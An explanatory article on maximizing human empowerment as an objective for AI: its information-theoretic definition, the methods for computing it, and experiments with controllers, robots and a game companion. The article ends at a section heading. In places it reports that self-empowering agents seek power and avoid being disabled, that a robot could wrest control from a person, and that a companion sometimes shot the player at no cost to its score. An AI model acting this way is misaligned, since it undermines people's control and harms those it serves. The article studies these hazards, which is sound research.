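# Maximizing human empowerment as an objective for AI

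## Helping people without knowing what they want

Maximizing human empowerment is a proposed objective for artificial intelligence. A machine with this objective tries to increase what people can bring about for themselves, rather than finding out what they want and providing it. "Empowerment" here means the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry into the states the agent later perceives. It is high when different actions reliably lead to different results, and zero when the agent's actions make no difference it can perceive. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the quantity as something an animal or a robot might seek for itself. Human empowerment is the same quantity for a person's actions and their outcomes, and later researchers made it the objective of robots, game characters and language assistants.

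*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a drawing of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C. In the left half, the robot tries to guess which door she wants and wrongly picks B. In the right half, it considers what she could reach instead of guessing, and opens both B and C. Door A is too small for her, and D leads to the same place as C, so opening them as well wouldn't let her reach anywhere new.

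To see why, suppose that what matters is the number of places she could be a few moments from now, including the corridor. With every door shut, there is only one. Opening B makes it two, and opening C as well makes it three. Opening all four doors still leaves it at three, so by this measure the robot has no reason to open A and D. It also has no reason to keep them shut, unless opening a door has some drawback.

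The scene is a cartoon, not an experiment. The robot on the right doesn't need a belief about where the person is going, but it still has to know how wide she is, where each door leads, and which places count as different.

### Guessing the goal

Du and colleagues describe the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person and the robot stand and which doors are open. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as opening a door or waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores how good the situation is. The agent learns by searching for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones.

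The person also has a policy, and a goal that the assistant cannot see. Since the assistant does not know her policy either, Du and colleagues include her movements in the rules for how the world changes, so to the assistant she is part of the environment, like the doors. The problem is that the reward should depend on where she wants to go, which the assistant does not know.

The usual answer is goal inference, which means guessing a person's aim from her behaviour and then helping with that aim. The assistant starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. It also has a model of how people act, which supplies the chance that someone with a given goal would take a given step. After every step it updates the list by Bayes' rule:

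P(goal | step) ∝ P(step | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose B and C start out equally likely and the person steps to the left. If people heading for B step left eight times in ten, and people heading for C four times in ten, the probability of B rises from one half to two thirds. A second step to the left raises it to four fifths. A robot that acts on its best guess now opens B.

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed a more formal version of the same approach, the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one reward that only the human knows. The machine does well only if the human gets what she wants, so it has a reason to watch her and learn what that is. Abbeel and Dragan also co-wrote the 2020 paper with Polani, who had co-written the 2005 one, so the challenge to goal inference comes partly from people who helped develop it.

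One problem is that the model of how people act may be false. Many systems assume that a person mostly picks the better action and occasionally slips at random, but real departures from the better action are often systematic. Someone may be avoiding a risk, or may misunderstand how the world responds to her actions. If the person in the corridor steps left to avoid a wet patch on the floor, the robot above still counts the step as evidence for B and becomes more confident.

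The list may also lack the true goal. Bayes' rule cannot repair this, because a goal that is not on the list has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. More observation only moves probability among the wrong goals. Listing every conceivable goal avoids this problem, but the AI then has to use the same few steps to tell many candidates apart.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) raise a deeper objection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They argue that assistance games assume the human has a true utility function (a fixed scoring of outcomes) and that behaviour would reveal it. Drawing on earlier work in economics and machine learning, they hold that human goals change and that observation is not enough to identify them. The corridor shows why observation can fall short. A person who wants to go through B takes the same steps as a person who wants what lies behind C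 but wrongly believes that B leads there, so watching them walk does not reveal which goal each has.

These objections do not rule out goal inference. A robot that assigns a probability of two thirds to B and one third to C, and can easily open both, would open both. The mistake in the drawing happens only if the robot commits to one guess. Du and colleagues found in their own simulations that inference was the better method when the list of goals was short and correct. The case for an alternative therefore depends on harder situations, where the right goal is missing from the list or where helping with one goal interferes with another.

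### Widening what a person can reach

The alternative is to leave the person's goal out of the reward. Du and colleagues give their assistant a reward with two parts. One covers things unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions when the assistant is a robot. The other is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight the designers choose. When the estimate is high, the person can reach many distinguishable situations through her own actions, and the hope is that the one she wants is among them.

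This approach has two potential benefits. The assistant can help without knowing the person's goal, which avoids the failures just described. The person also keeps the choice, because the assistant expands her options and she decides which to pursue.

The second promise would matter even if inference were perfect. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot that has correctly guessed her destination could move the objects or carry her. Both get her there, but only clearing the path leaves her as the main actor. An objective that rewards only arrival does not distinguish between the two, while one that rewards her ability to act favours clearing the path, at least as long as she can walk. Du and colleagues concede that either kind of help may suit, depending on the context, and that nobody has drawn a sharp line between assisting people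 with a task and doing it for them.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives a further motive that applies to robots. Robots increasingly share homes and workplaces with people, where they will meet situations that nobody wrote instructions for, so they need some general guidance. An instruction in ordinary words, such as "do no harm", is of little use to a machine that cannot tell what harm is, and lawyers argue in court over what the word covers. A robot can instead calculate empowerment from its own model of actions and effects, without having to interpret any words. Language models now handle such instructions far better than the robots of 2017 could, but the words are still ambiguous.

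### From a rule of conduct to a measure

The idea that good conduct widens choice is older than the mathematics. It goes back at least to Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. His "ethical imperative" was to act always so as to increase the number of choices, and he meant it as a rule that people set for themselves. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, a lecture to family therapists in Paris, von Foerster (1991) separated moral codes, with which people tell others "thou shalt", from ethics, in which a person can only tell himself "I shall". In a booklet of his maxims, *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc*, von Foerster (1995) therefore preferred to word the rule in the first person, as "I always act so as to increase the number of choices."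 People who build the rule into machines have kept its content but dropped the restriction that a person can only set it for himself.

The rule also doesn't define what counts as a choice. *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016), a tribute on Paul Pangaro's website, uses the word to mean viable and appropriate alternatives in the situation at hand, not just more options. By that definition, Door A would not count, since nobody of the person's size could use it. Door D is harder to classify because it is viable but redundant. Whether it adds a choice depends on whether she cares how she gets to the place behind it.

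Salge and Polani list the rule among the precursors of empowerment, alongside work by Rainer Oesterreich and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Oesterreich argued in 1979 that agents should act so that their different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes. Seligman argued in 1975 that people suffer mentally when their actions seem to have random effects or none.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv came to the subject from biology and artificial life. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function for every task, but Klyubin and colleagues wanted one that would work for any creature in any environment, and they looked for what familiar goals have in common. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, gives three examples: sugar lets a bacterium live longer and so reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more mates to choose from, and money gives a person more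 opportunities. Players of the board game Othello had discovered something similar when they began to value "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, as a sign of a good position.

Counting moves does not work as a general measure, however, because different moves can lead to the same result. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control, while an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from. The measure therefore depends on which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which produces one result for someone who only looks at the page but two for someone who also feels the hand move. They count the results that the agent itself can perceive and could bring about, whether or not it ever does. They summarize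 the advice that follows as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues proposed that an agent maximize its own options. They say openly that an agent with no better idea of what to do should then seek status, money, power and control. That may be harmless for a simulated creature in a maze, but a capable machine with this objective would seek power. The assistance proposal keeps the same measure of empowerment but applies it to the person's actions instead of the machine's. The machine then works to widen the person's options, and that part of its reward doesn't increase when it widens its own.

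*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an earlier work on advanced AI, also aims to leave people in control. Its listed motivations include "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny", and Yudkowsky did not want humanity to hand its future to an external god, even a humane one. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait. But the AI would also work out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster, and that prediction could override what they decide today. This requires inferring the goals of humanity as a whole, whereas the empowerment proposal tries to reach a similar end without inferring goals.

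Heitzig and Potham propose, as a working hypothesis, that an AI system can be both safe and useful without considering people's actual goals at all. An assistant could be one without the other. Safety depends on whether a machine that maximizes human empowerment keeps people in charge, or whether measured empowerment can rise while they lose control. To be useful, the machine must also serve what people want, including when they want to be carried down the hallway. Heitzig and Potham also think the 2005 measure is unsuited to this purpose as it stands, because a number of bits has no clear connection to anyone's ability to attain a goal.

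## How empowerment is measured

The bits come from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to describe how much information a sender can get to a receiver over a noisy line, one that may garble the signal. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent and its surroundings as such a line. The agent sends by acting and receives by perceiving the result a few moments later. Everything in between, such as walls, doors and other people, is the line. Empowerment is the most information this line could carry.

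### From uncertainty to capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. For a variable S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An even choice among eight things has 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions settle it. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

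Knowing which action A the agent took usually removes some of the uncertainty about the state S that follows. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over actions, is the conditional entropy H(S | A). The part that goes away is the mutual information:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This is zero if every action has the same result, and it equals H(S) if the action settles the result completely.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, though. A person who always turns left at a fork sends no information by turning, even if the right-hand path is open to her. The last step is therefore to take the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing the actions, which information theory calls the channel capacity. Starting from a present state s, empowerment is

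E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent perceives after the last one, so the value depends on the agent's sensors as well as on what it can do. Both 2005 papers define empowerment as this capacity. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) extends the definition to agents that know something about their starting situation.

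The agent's freedom to choose its actions also matters because a record of what someone did and what happened next can mix up correlation and causation. People carry umbrellas on wet days, so an observer can infer something about the weather from an umbrella, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore uses the probabilities that come from intervening, which means setting the action independently of everything else and seeing what follows. An assistant can rarely set a person's actions at random to see what happens, so it has to rely on a model of what those actions do, and the accuracy of the value it computes depends on that model.

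### Counting cells

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result, so H(S′ | A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S′). This entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Each doubling of that number adds one bit.

An agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it moves into a wall, it stays in place. From open floor it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into walls, so three of the five actions have the same result and the agent can reach only three cells, which gives 1.58 bits. This is the maximum mutual information, and the agent achieves it by making the three cells equally likely. If it chose its five actions equally often, it would stay in the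 corner three times out of five, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits.

With more steps the numbers grow. On open floor, Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells within n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1. Counting cells in the same way for two other positions gives these values:

| Position | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
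| Corner of a large room | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
| Centre of a three-by-three room | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the open floor. If the agent couldn't move it, the box got in the way, and five-step empowerment near it fell from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. If the agent could push the box and perceive where it went, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end in the same place with the box in several different positions. The calculation was the same in both cases and included nothing specific to boxes.

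### Unreliable actions

Now suppose an agent has two actions that normally lead to different outcomes, but the outcomes swap 10% of the time. If the agent takes both actions equally often, both outcomes are equally likely and H(S′) is 1 bit. But someone who knows the action still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the same as for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The pair of actions therefore carries 0.53 bits instead of 1.

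*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states an agent can bring about, so 0.53 bits is about 1.4 options. If the two outcomes swap half the time, the agent has no control and its empowerment is zero. If they swap every time, empowerment returns to 1 bit, because the agent's action still determines the outcome. A switch that is always reversed is as dependable as a normal one for someone who knows about the reversal. A person who doesn't know has the same measured empowerment but would probably describe her situation differently.

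Jung and colleagues use a small taxi problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, to show the effect of noise. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off, and one time in five it moves in a random direction. It has six actions, which make 216 possible sequences of three. Across the states they plotted, those sequences produced between about 5 and 16 effective outcomes (2.2 to 4.0 bits). Squares in the middle scored higher than corners. Squares close to a waiting passenger also gained, as did squares close to the destination once the passenger was in the car, because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere. These places are also the taxi driver's subgoals, although the calculation contained no information about the job.

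### Having an option and using it

The distribution of actions that achieves the maximum is used only to score a state. Du and colleagues call it a "probing" distribution and point out that it never generates behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a human who shares an environment with a robot, and likewise notes that the maximizing distribution does not predict what the human will do.

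An agent that maximizes its own empowerment needs a separate rule for choosing actions. Most studies use a greedy rule. The agent predicts which state each available action would lead to, computes the empowerment of that state, and takes the action with the highest result. If an action can lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment.

Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with a cliff. An agent may prefer to stand where it could jump off, because that gives it one more option. It won't jump, because at the bottom it would be broken or face a long climb, and either way it would have fewer options. If its movements are unreliable, the same calculation keeps it a little back from the edge, where it is less likely to fall.

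An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment is rewarded as much for giving her an option she would never use as for giving her one she uses every day. A later variant, effective empowerment, doesn't take the maximum over all the ways she could act. It measures how much information her actions carry about future states when she behaves as she actually does.

### Acting blind, and how far to look ahead

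Most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, meaning the agent is assumed to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance and carry it out without adjusting to what it observes along the way. This simplifies the calculation, because a sequence of ten actions can be treated as a single action with one result.

Open-loop empowerment can also miss control that a person has. Imagine a lever that moves a platform up or down, where the direction that raises the platform is random each time. After the first step, an arrow lights up to show that direction. An agent that had to choose its pull before seeing the arrow would have no control over the platform, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that sees the arrow first can send the platform either way, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

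Salge, Glackin and Polani expected in 2013 that allowing feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation, but they also cite work by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* uses the closed-loop form, which allows feedback, because the human observes the state as she acts. It replaces ordinary mutual information with *directed* information, which lets each action depend on what has happened so far but not on what comes later. The closed-loop form seems better for measuring what people can do, since people can usually see what is happening as they act.

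The main number a designer has to choose is the horizon, n. With a horizon of one step, the centre of a three-by-three room has the same empowerment as open floor, as the table shows. With two steps the walls begin to reduce it, and with five the difference is almost three bits. A short horizon also leaves out distant objects, so the pushable box doesn't affect the empowerment of an agent that can't reach it in n steps.

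A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze. With a horizon of five steps, the values ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells), so the agent could tell a good position from a bad one. Salge, Glackin and Polani observe that if the agent looked 100 steps ahead, it could get from any cell to any other, and every cell would have the same score. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

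In the maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the others, even though the calculation never covered the whole maze. Nobody has worked out in general when empowerment over a moderate horizon reflects the structure of the whole environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani think the environment must be much the same throughout, because an n-step calculation cannot account for places beyond those steps where different rules apply.

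Choosing the horizon, or how far ahead to look when measuring empowerment, is harder for a person than for an agent in a maze because a person can lose options over very different lengths of time. A robot that looks ten seconds ahead can detect that it is blocking someone's path, but not that she is forgetting how to do something because the robot always does it for her. Du and colleagues list the horizon as a hyperparameter, a setting that designers choose before training, and the definition of empowerment doesn't determine its value.

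### Computing the value

When actions have no random effects, a program can try every sequence of actions and count the distinct results. But five actions over ten steps already make almost ten million sequences, even though they lead to only 221 cells on an open grid. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) samples some of the sequences instead of trying them all. A 2011 method from Tom Anthony and colleagues keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from where those end.

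When actions have random results, counting the reachable outcomes no longer works, and the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. It starts by giving every action the same probability. Then it scores each action by how much its results differ from the average across all actions, raises the probability of actions with high scores, and repeats until the empowerment estimate stops changing.

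Suppose, for example, that one action always leads left, another always leads right, and a third leads to either at random. Each starts with probability one third. The first two score 1 bit each, and the third scores 0 because its outcomes have the same distribution as the average over all three actions. The algorithm multiplies each probability by 2 to the power of the score and rescales, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. After the next round, the third action's probability is 0.11. The capacity estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.80 to 0.89 bits and converges to 1. The random action's probability approaches zero, so having it available doesn't change the agent's empowerment.

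The algorithm needs the probability of every result for every sequence of actions, which is feasible for small grids but not for anything like a robot arm. Continuous positions and speeds add another problem. If an agent could set and read a position with perfect precision, it could store any amount of information in the decimal places, and its empowerment would be infinite. Noise prevents this in real machines, but simulations often have none, so the designer has to add some, and the amount affects the calculated empowerment.

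The crudest fix is to divide the continuous quantity into bins and treat each bin as one state. Salge, Glackin and Polani show how this can mislead, using an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent appears to have two options, because one direction rounds to 1 and the other to 2. At 1.0 both directions round to 1, so it appears to have only one. This difference comes entirely from the rounding, since the line is the same at both points. If the bins are very narrow, every action seems to have its own result and every state gets the maximum score.

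Jung and colleagues avoid bins by sampling possible results for each action sequence from a model with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. They use the samples to estimate the scores inside the Blahut–Arimoto loop. The method works for a wide range of systems, but it is slow. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that all of its published applications ran offline. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) also argues that repeated sampling of this kind takes too much computation for a robot to do while operating, and proposes a faster replacement.

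A much quicker method assumes that, near the present state, results depend on actions in a straight-line way, with Gaussian noise on top. The problem then splits into separate channels, one for each independent direction in which the agent can push the result. The designer sets a limit P on the total strength of the actions, and the empowerment is

E = max over P₁, P₂, … of Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

where gᵢ is how strongly actions affect direction i compared with the noise, and the Pᵢ add up to at most P. The best split goes first to the direction with the largest g and moves on to others as returns diminish, a procedure known as water-filling. Researchers still use this method, for example in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026).

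The faster method has a drawback, because P can change which states rank higher. Compare a state with a single strong direction (g = 4) with a state that has two weaker ones (g = 2 each). At P = 1, the first state has more empowerment (1.16 bits against 1), but at P = 6 the second does (2.81 bits against 2.32). Salge, Glackin and Polani found such reversals in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, standing upright was the position with the most empowerment. With a strong one, the area around the lowest point became attractive too, and in some runs the pendulum stayed there.

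For larger problems, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) estimates a lower bound on empowerment. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it equals the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the result. A program can therefore learn to guess the action from the result, and the better it guesses, the more information the result must contain. Poor guesses can make the estimate too low but never too high. With the two actions that swap 10% of the time, a program that correctly assigns 90% probability to the likelier action recovers the full 0.53 bits, and one that assigns it only 70% gets 0.36.

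This method needs no model of how the world works, and it made the measure usable beyond small problems. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this as its reason for adopting the method. But a low estimate is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the agent has little control or that the guesser has not learned enough yet. Du and colleagues found all the existing methods too slow for training an assistant with people in the loop, so they used the spread of sampled end states as a rough substitute.

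### What agents do when they maximize it

The best-known early result comes from Klyubin and colleagues, who in 2008 had a program control a cart with a pole hinged to it. They did not give the program the usual goal of keeping the pole upright. At each step, it pushed the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, choosing the push that led to the higher ten-step empowerment. It sensed only the pole's angle, divided into 101 bins. To score one state, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points.

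The program balanced the pole. When the pole is nearly upright, different pushes send it to many different angles. Once it leans beyond a critical angle, it falls whatever the program does, and empowerment is zero. States in which the pole leaned to one side while swinging back scored up to 0.07 bits higher than upright, but the program could not reach them with its own pushes. The balancing therefore depended on the greedy rule and the physics of the cart as well as on the measure.

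Jung and colleagues extended this to systems whose rules the program had to learn as it went. According to Salge, Glackin and Polani, a pendulum under this kind of control swung up from a distant starting position and stayed upright, even when the motor was so weak that it needed several swings. Similar controllers rode a simulated bicycle and handled a double pendulum. The greedy rule never accepts a worse state if a better one is available, so it gets stuck in a maze, where the agent can stay at a minor peak forever. A swinging pendulum can't stop halfway, so it has to pass through worse states and happens to reach better ones beyond them.

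An agent that maximizes its own empowerment also avoids breaking down, even if the designer adds no penalty for it. A robot that has stopped working can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero, and the calculation steers it away from states that lead to a breakdown. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot, built by Leu and colleagues in 2013, that followed a person while trying to keep its own empowerment high. The following behavior was programmed in the ordinary way, but the robot also avoided walls and a narrow passage where it could have got stuck.

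These results are limited evidence of how well the measure works in general, because the tasks suit it. Jung and colleagues say that it fits problems where the point is to keep a system "alive", and balancing poles and riding bicycles are both like this. In all of these tasks, the state people want is also the one that leaves most room for action. Salge, Glackin and Polani say that the method won't aim for a desired state if that state has low empowerment. For example, a controller that keeps a pendulum upright wouldn't help someone who wanted it to hang still.

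A little evidence suggests that measured empowerment also tracks something people care about. Salge and Polani cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. That fits Seligman's view that people suffer when their actions seem to make no difference. But a control task already has a goal, and being able to steer helps with almost any goal in it. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who are already in control would want more empowerment.

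## Robots that protect a person's ability to act

The controllers described so far maximized their own empowerment. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should also raise the empowerment of the person it works with. They presented this as a replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure anyone or, by doing nothing, let anyone come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey people's orders unless that would break the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that would break the First or Second.

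Asimov later argued that his laws describe what people expect of any tool, which should be safe, do what its user wants, and last. Salge and Polani look for quantities that would give a robot roughly these properties without rules in words. They don't try to reproduce exactly what a robot would do under the laws. When they wrote, robots could not interpret "harm" in the First Law, and the Second Law requires even more, because a robot would have to interpret any order it was given. Several of Asimov's stories are also about robots that find loopholes in the laws.

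Many factory robots switch off whenever a person comes near, so they don't need to interpret anything. But a care robot may have to catch an old person who falls, and a self-driving car may have to move to avoid a collision, as Salge wrote in The Conversation in 2017.

Rules written in words have since become more practical for robots to apply. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write rules for robots from examples of dangerous situations, then tested whether a model following those rules would recognize undesirable instructions. With the best rules, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than it did with rules that people had written. Sermanet and colleagues expect the rules to differ with local law and culture, whereas Salge and Polani wanted a principle that would work unchanged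 for any robot in any situation.

### Three channels

A person and a robot in the same room can each act and perceive, so a program can compute the channel capacity from either one's actions to either one's sensors. Salge and Polani use three of the four possible pairings. In each case, the robot chooses its actions to raise the channel capacity.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Intended effect | Law it stands in for |
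|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person | Person | The robot protects the person and stays out of her way | First |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person | Robot | The robot stays where the person can affect it and reacts to her reliably | Second |
| Robot empowerment | Robot | Robot | The robot keeps itself working | Third |

Salge and Polani's simulations use a flat room with obstacles, where the person and the robot each perceive only their own position. For every place the robot could stand, the program computes one of the three values, which gives a map of better and worse positions. Salge and Polani did not test a robot that used these maps to move.

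### Keeping the robot running

In one simulation, a safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever it is within a fixed distance of the person. Within that distance the robot can't act, so its own empowerment is zero. Just outside it, the robot's empowerment depends on how well it can predict where she will go. Salge and Polani drew 2,000 random paths for the person over the next three steps and compared two models of her movement. With the more accurate model, in which she tended to walk towards the upper left, the area of low empowerment shifted that way and its edge became sharper. A robot that can predict her this well can stay closer to her on the side she is walking away from.

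A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore tend to avoid people it can't predict. If those people could repair or recharge it, and its time horizon were long enough to include this, it might approach them instead. Otherwise, its objective gives it no reason to stay near anyone, and Salge and Polani expect it to drift away over time.

### Clearing the person's way

Human empowerment gives the robot a reason to help. In another simulation, a laser beam stops the person from passing but can't damage the robot, which can block the beam with its body. When the person is close to the beam, her empowerment is highest if the robot stands towards the right-hand wall, where the beam comes from, because she can then walk past. If she is too far away to reach the beam within the horizon, blocking it doesn't change where she can go, so the robot has no reason to do it.

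In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge said that the person standing next to the beam implies that she wants to cross. But the calculation doesn't estimate what she wants, so the robot would also block the beam for someone who had only stopped to look at it.

The map also has low values right around the person, where the robot's body would get in her way. Farther away, the map is flat because the robot can't affect what she can do from there. A robot that starts there has nothing to guide it towards her, even if it could help once it arrived.

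Salge gives everyday examples of the same principle in The Conversation. Opening a locked door would raise a person's empowerment, restraining her would lower it for a while, and badly injuring her could remove it. A robot with a fixed rule against pushing people would let a falling object hit her, but one that protects her empowerment could push her out of the way. In the film *I, Robot*, robots confine people to keep them safe. Salge argues that the principle would prevent this because confinement lowers people's empowerment. This argument assumes that the robot's calculation includes what people can no longer do when confined.

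To make any of these calculations, the robot has to recognize which object in the room is the person, and it needs a model of what she can do and perceive.

### Staying within reach

Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment to stop the robot from drifting away. They first computed it for the room with the safety mechanism, where the person can switch the robot off by walking towards it or leave it running by staying away. At the shutdown distance, her choice affects where the robot ends up, so her actions carry information into the robot's sensors. The map of transfer empowerment therefore has a ring of slightly higher values around her at that distance.

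A robot that maximized this quantity alone would wait on the verge of being switched off. This would be of little use to the person, but Salge and Polani use the shutdown mechanism only as a simple stand-in for the many ways a person might influence a robot.

In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear view of her. Transfer empowerment is comparatively high wherever the robot can see her but isn't close enough to shut down. Salge and Polani call this "operational proximity", meaning the person's actions can affect the robot even if they are far apart.

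The robot can increase transfer empowerment by reacting to her more reliably. Suppose she has four gestures and the robot makes a different movement in response to each. Her gestures then carry 2 bits of information into its position, compared with none if it ignores them. They still carry 2 bits if the robot always goes left when she points right. Salge and Polani suggest that she could learn which gestures produce which movements and use them as commands. This falls well short of the Second Law, because she has to learn the robot's responses, and those may not include what she wants to order.

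The copying was built into the simulation, so the map shows that a responsive robot scores well, but not that a robot would learn to respond. Five years later, in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) trained programs to respond. One program knew which of several landmarks was the target and sent symbols to a second program, which had to go to that landmark. Programs that train together can come to rely on their partner behaving in a particular way, and then fail when that behavior changes.

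To discourage this, van der Heiden and colleagues added a form of transfer empowerment to the training reward. They measured how much information one program's action could carry into the other's next action, so only a reaction counted. They report that this improved performance in three tasks of increasing difficulty. But the extra reward doesn't measure whether a reaction is useful, so the programs still needed the ordinary reward for reaching the target.

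Transfer empowerment can also run from the robot's actions to the person's sensors, and this too would keep the robot near her. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction because a robot can change how it reacts to a person but can't redesign how she reacts to it, and because she shouldn't have to adapt for the robot's benefit.

The other reason is that the person and the robot can't both fully control the same thing, such as where the robot goes. The maps of the room with the safety mechanism show this trade-off, because the robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring where the person gains influence over the robot. A robot rewarded for its influence over what the person perceives would have an incentive to take control away from the person.

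### A companion in a dungeon game

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) had already tried a similar combination on a computer-controlled ally in a simple dungeon game. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns, and each can move, shoot or wait. The companion predicts what might follow from each of its actions and chooses the one with the highest expected score:

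score = 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment

Here, transfer runs from the companion to the player, the direction that Salge and Polani advised against a year later. All three values are normally calculated two moves ahead. The score has no separate term for killing enemies or finding the exit.

The companion nevertheless shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, and would have done so even if the enemy had posed no threat to the companion. It also stayed close without blocking the player's movement, preferring the squares diagonal to the player. Its own empowerment was higher in open rooms, where it had more places to go, but with a transfer weight of at least 0.3 it followed the player through a narrow corridor.

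The first version of the companion also fled from the player. It treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it avoided the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by adding a trust assumption. When the program predicts what the player will do, it leaves out actions that are likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider some such assumption strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. But the designers build the assumption in, and the companion doesn't check whether it holds for a particular player.

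The game's health points caused another problem. A player with one point left could do everything that a player with ten could, so losing the other nine didn't reduce empowerment over the next two moves. The companion only protected the player when it looked ahead more moves than the player had health points left. According to Salge, it also occasionally shot the player, because doing so didn't change its score.

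Looking further ahead would have helped, but it would have required much more computation. Guckelsberger and colleagues instead made actions less reliable as health fell. Players with half their health left fail at half of what they try, so an injury reduces their empowerment immediately.

They also tested what happens when enemies threaten the player and the companion at the same time. If the player would only lose some health, the companion escaped its own attacker first and let the player take the hit. It then killed the player's attacker before dealing with its own. If the player had just one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. The First Law would have required it to prevent the injury in both cases. Salge and Polani argue that saving itself first may well have been in the player's interest, since the player lost a little health but kept an ally.

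All of this evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed the scenarios themselves, watched what the companion did, and adjusted the method when it misbehaved. They left whether people enjoy playing with such a companion to later work. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) used the same framework to create opponents by having game characters minimize the player's empowerment.

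### Choosing the weights

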